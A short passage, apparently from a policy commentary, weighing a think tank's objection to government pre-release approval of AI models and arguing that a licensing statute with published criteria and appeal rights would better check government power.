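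The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects on more political grounds. It warns that any power to approve models before release will become a tool for whichever administration inherits it, and prefers the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024. The concern is reasonable, especially given the administration's poor relations with Anthropic before June. But the government forced two models off the market without a licensing statute, so declining to pass one would not remove the danger. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would at least give a company grounds to challenge the government's decision.
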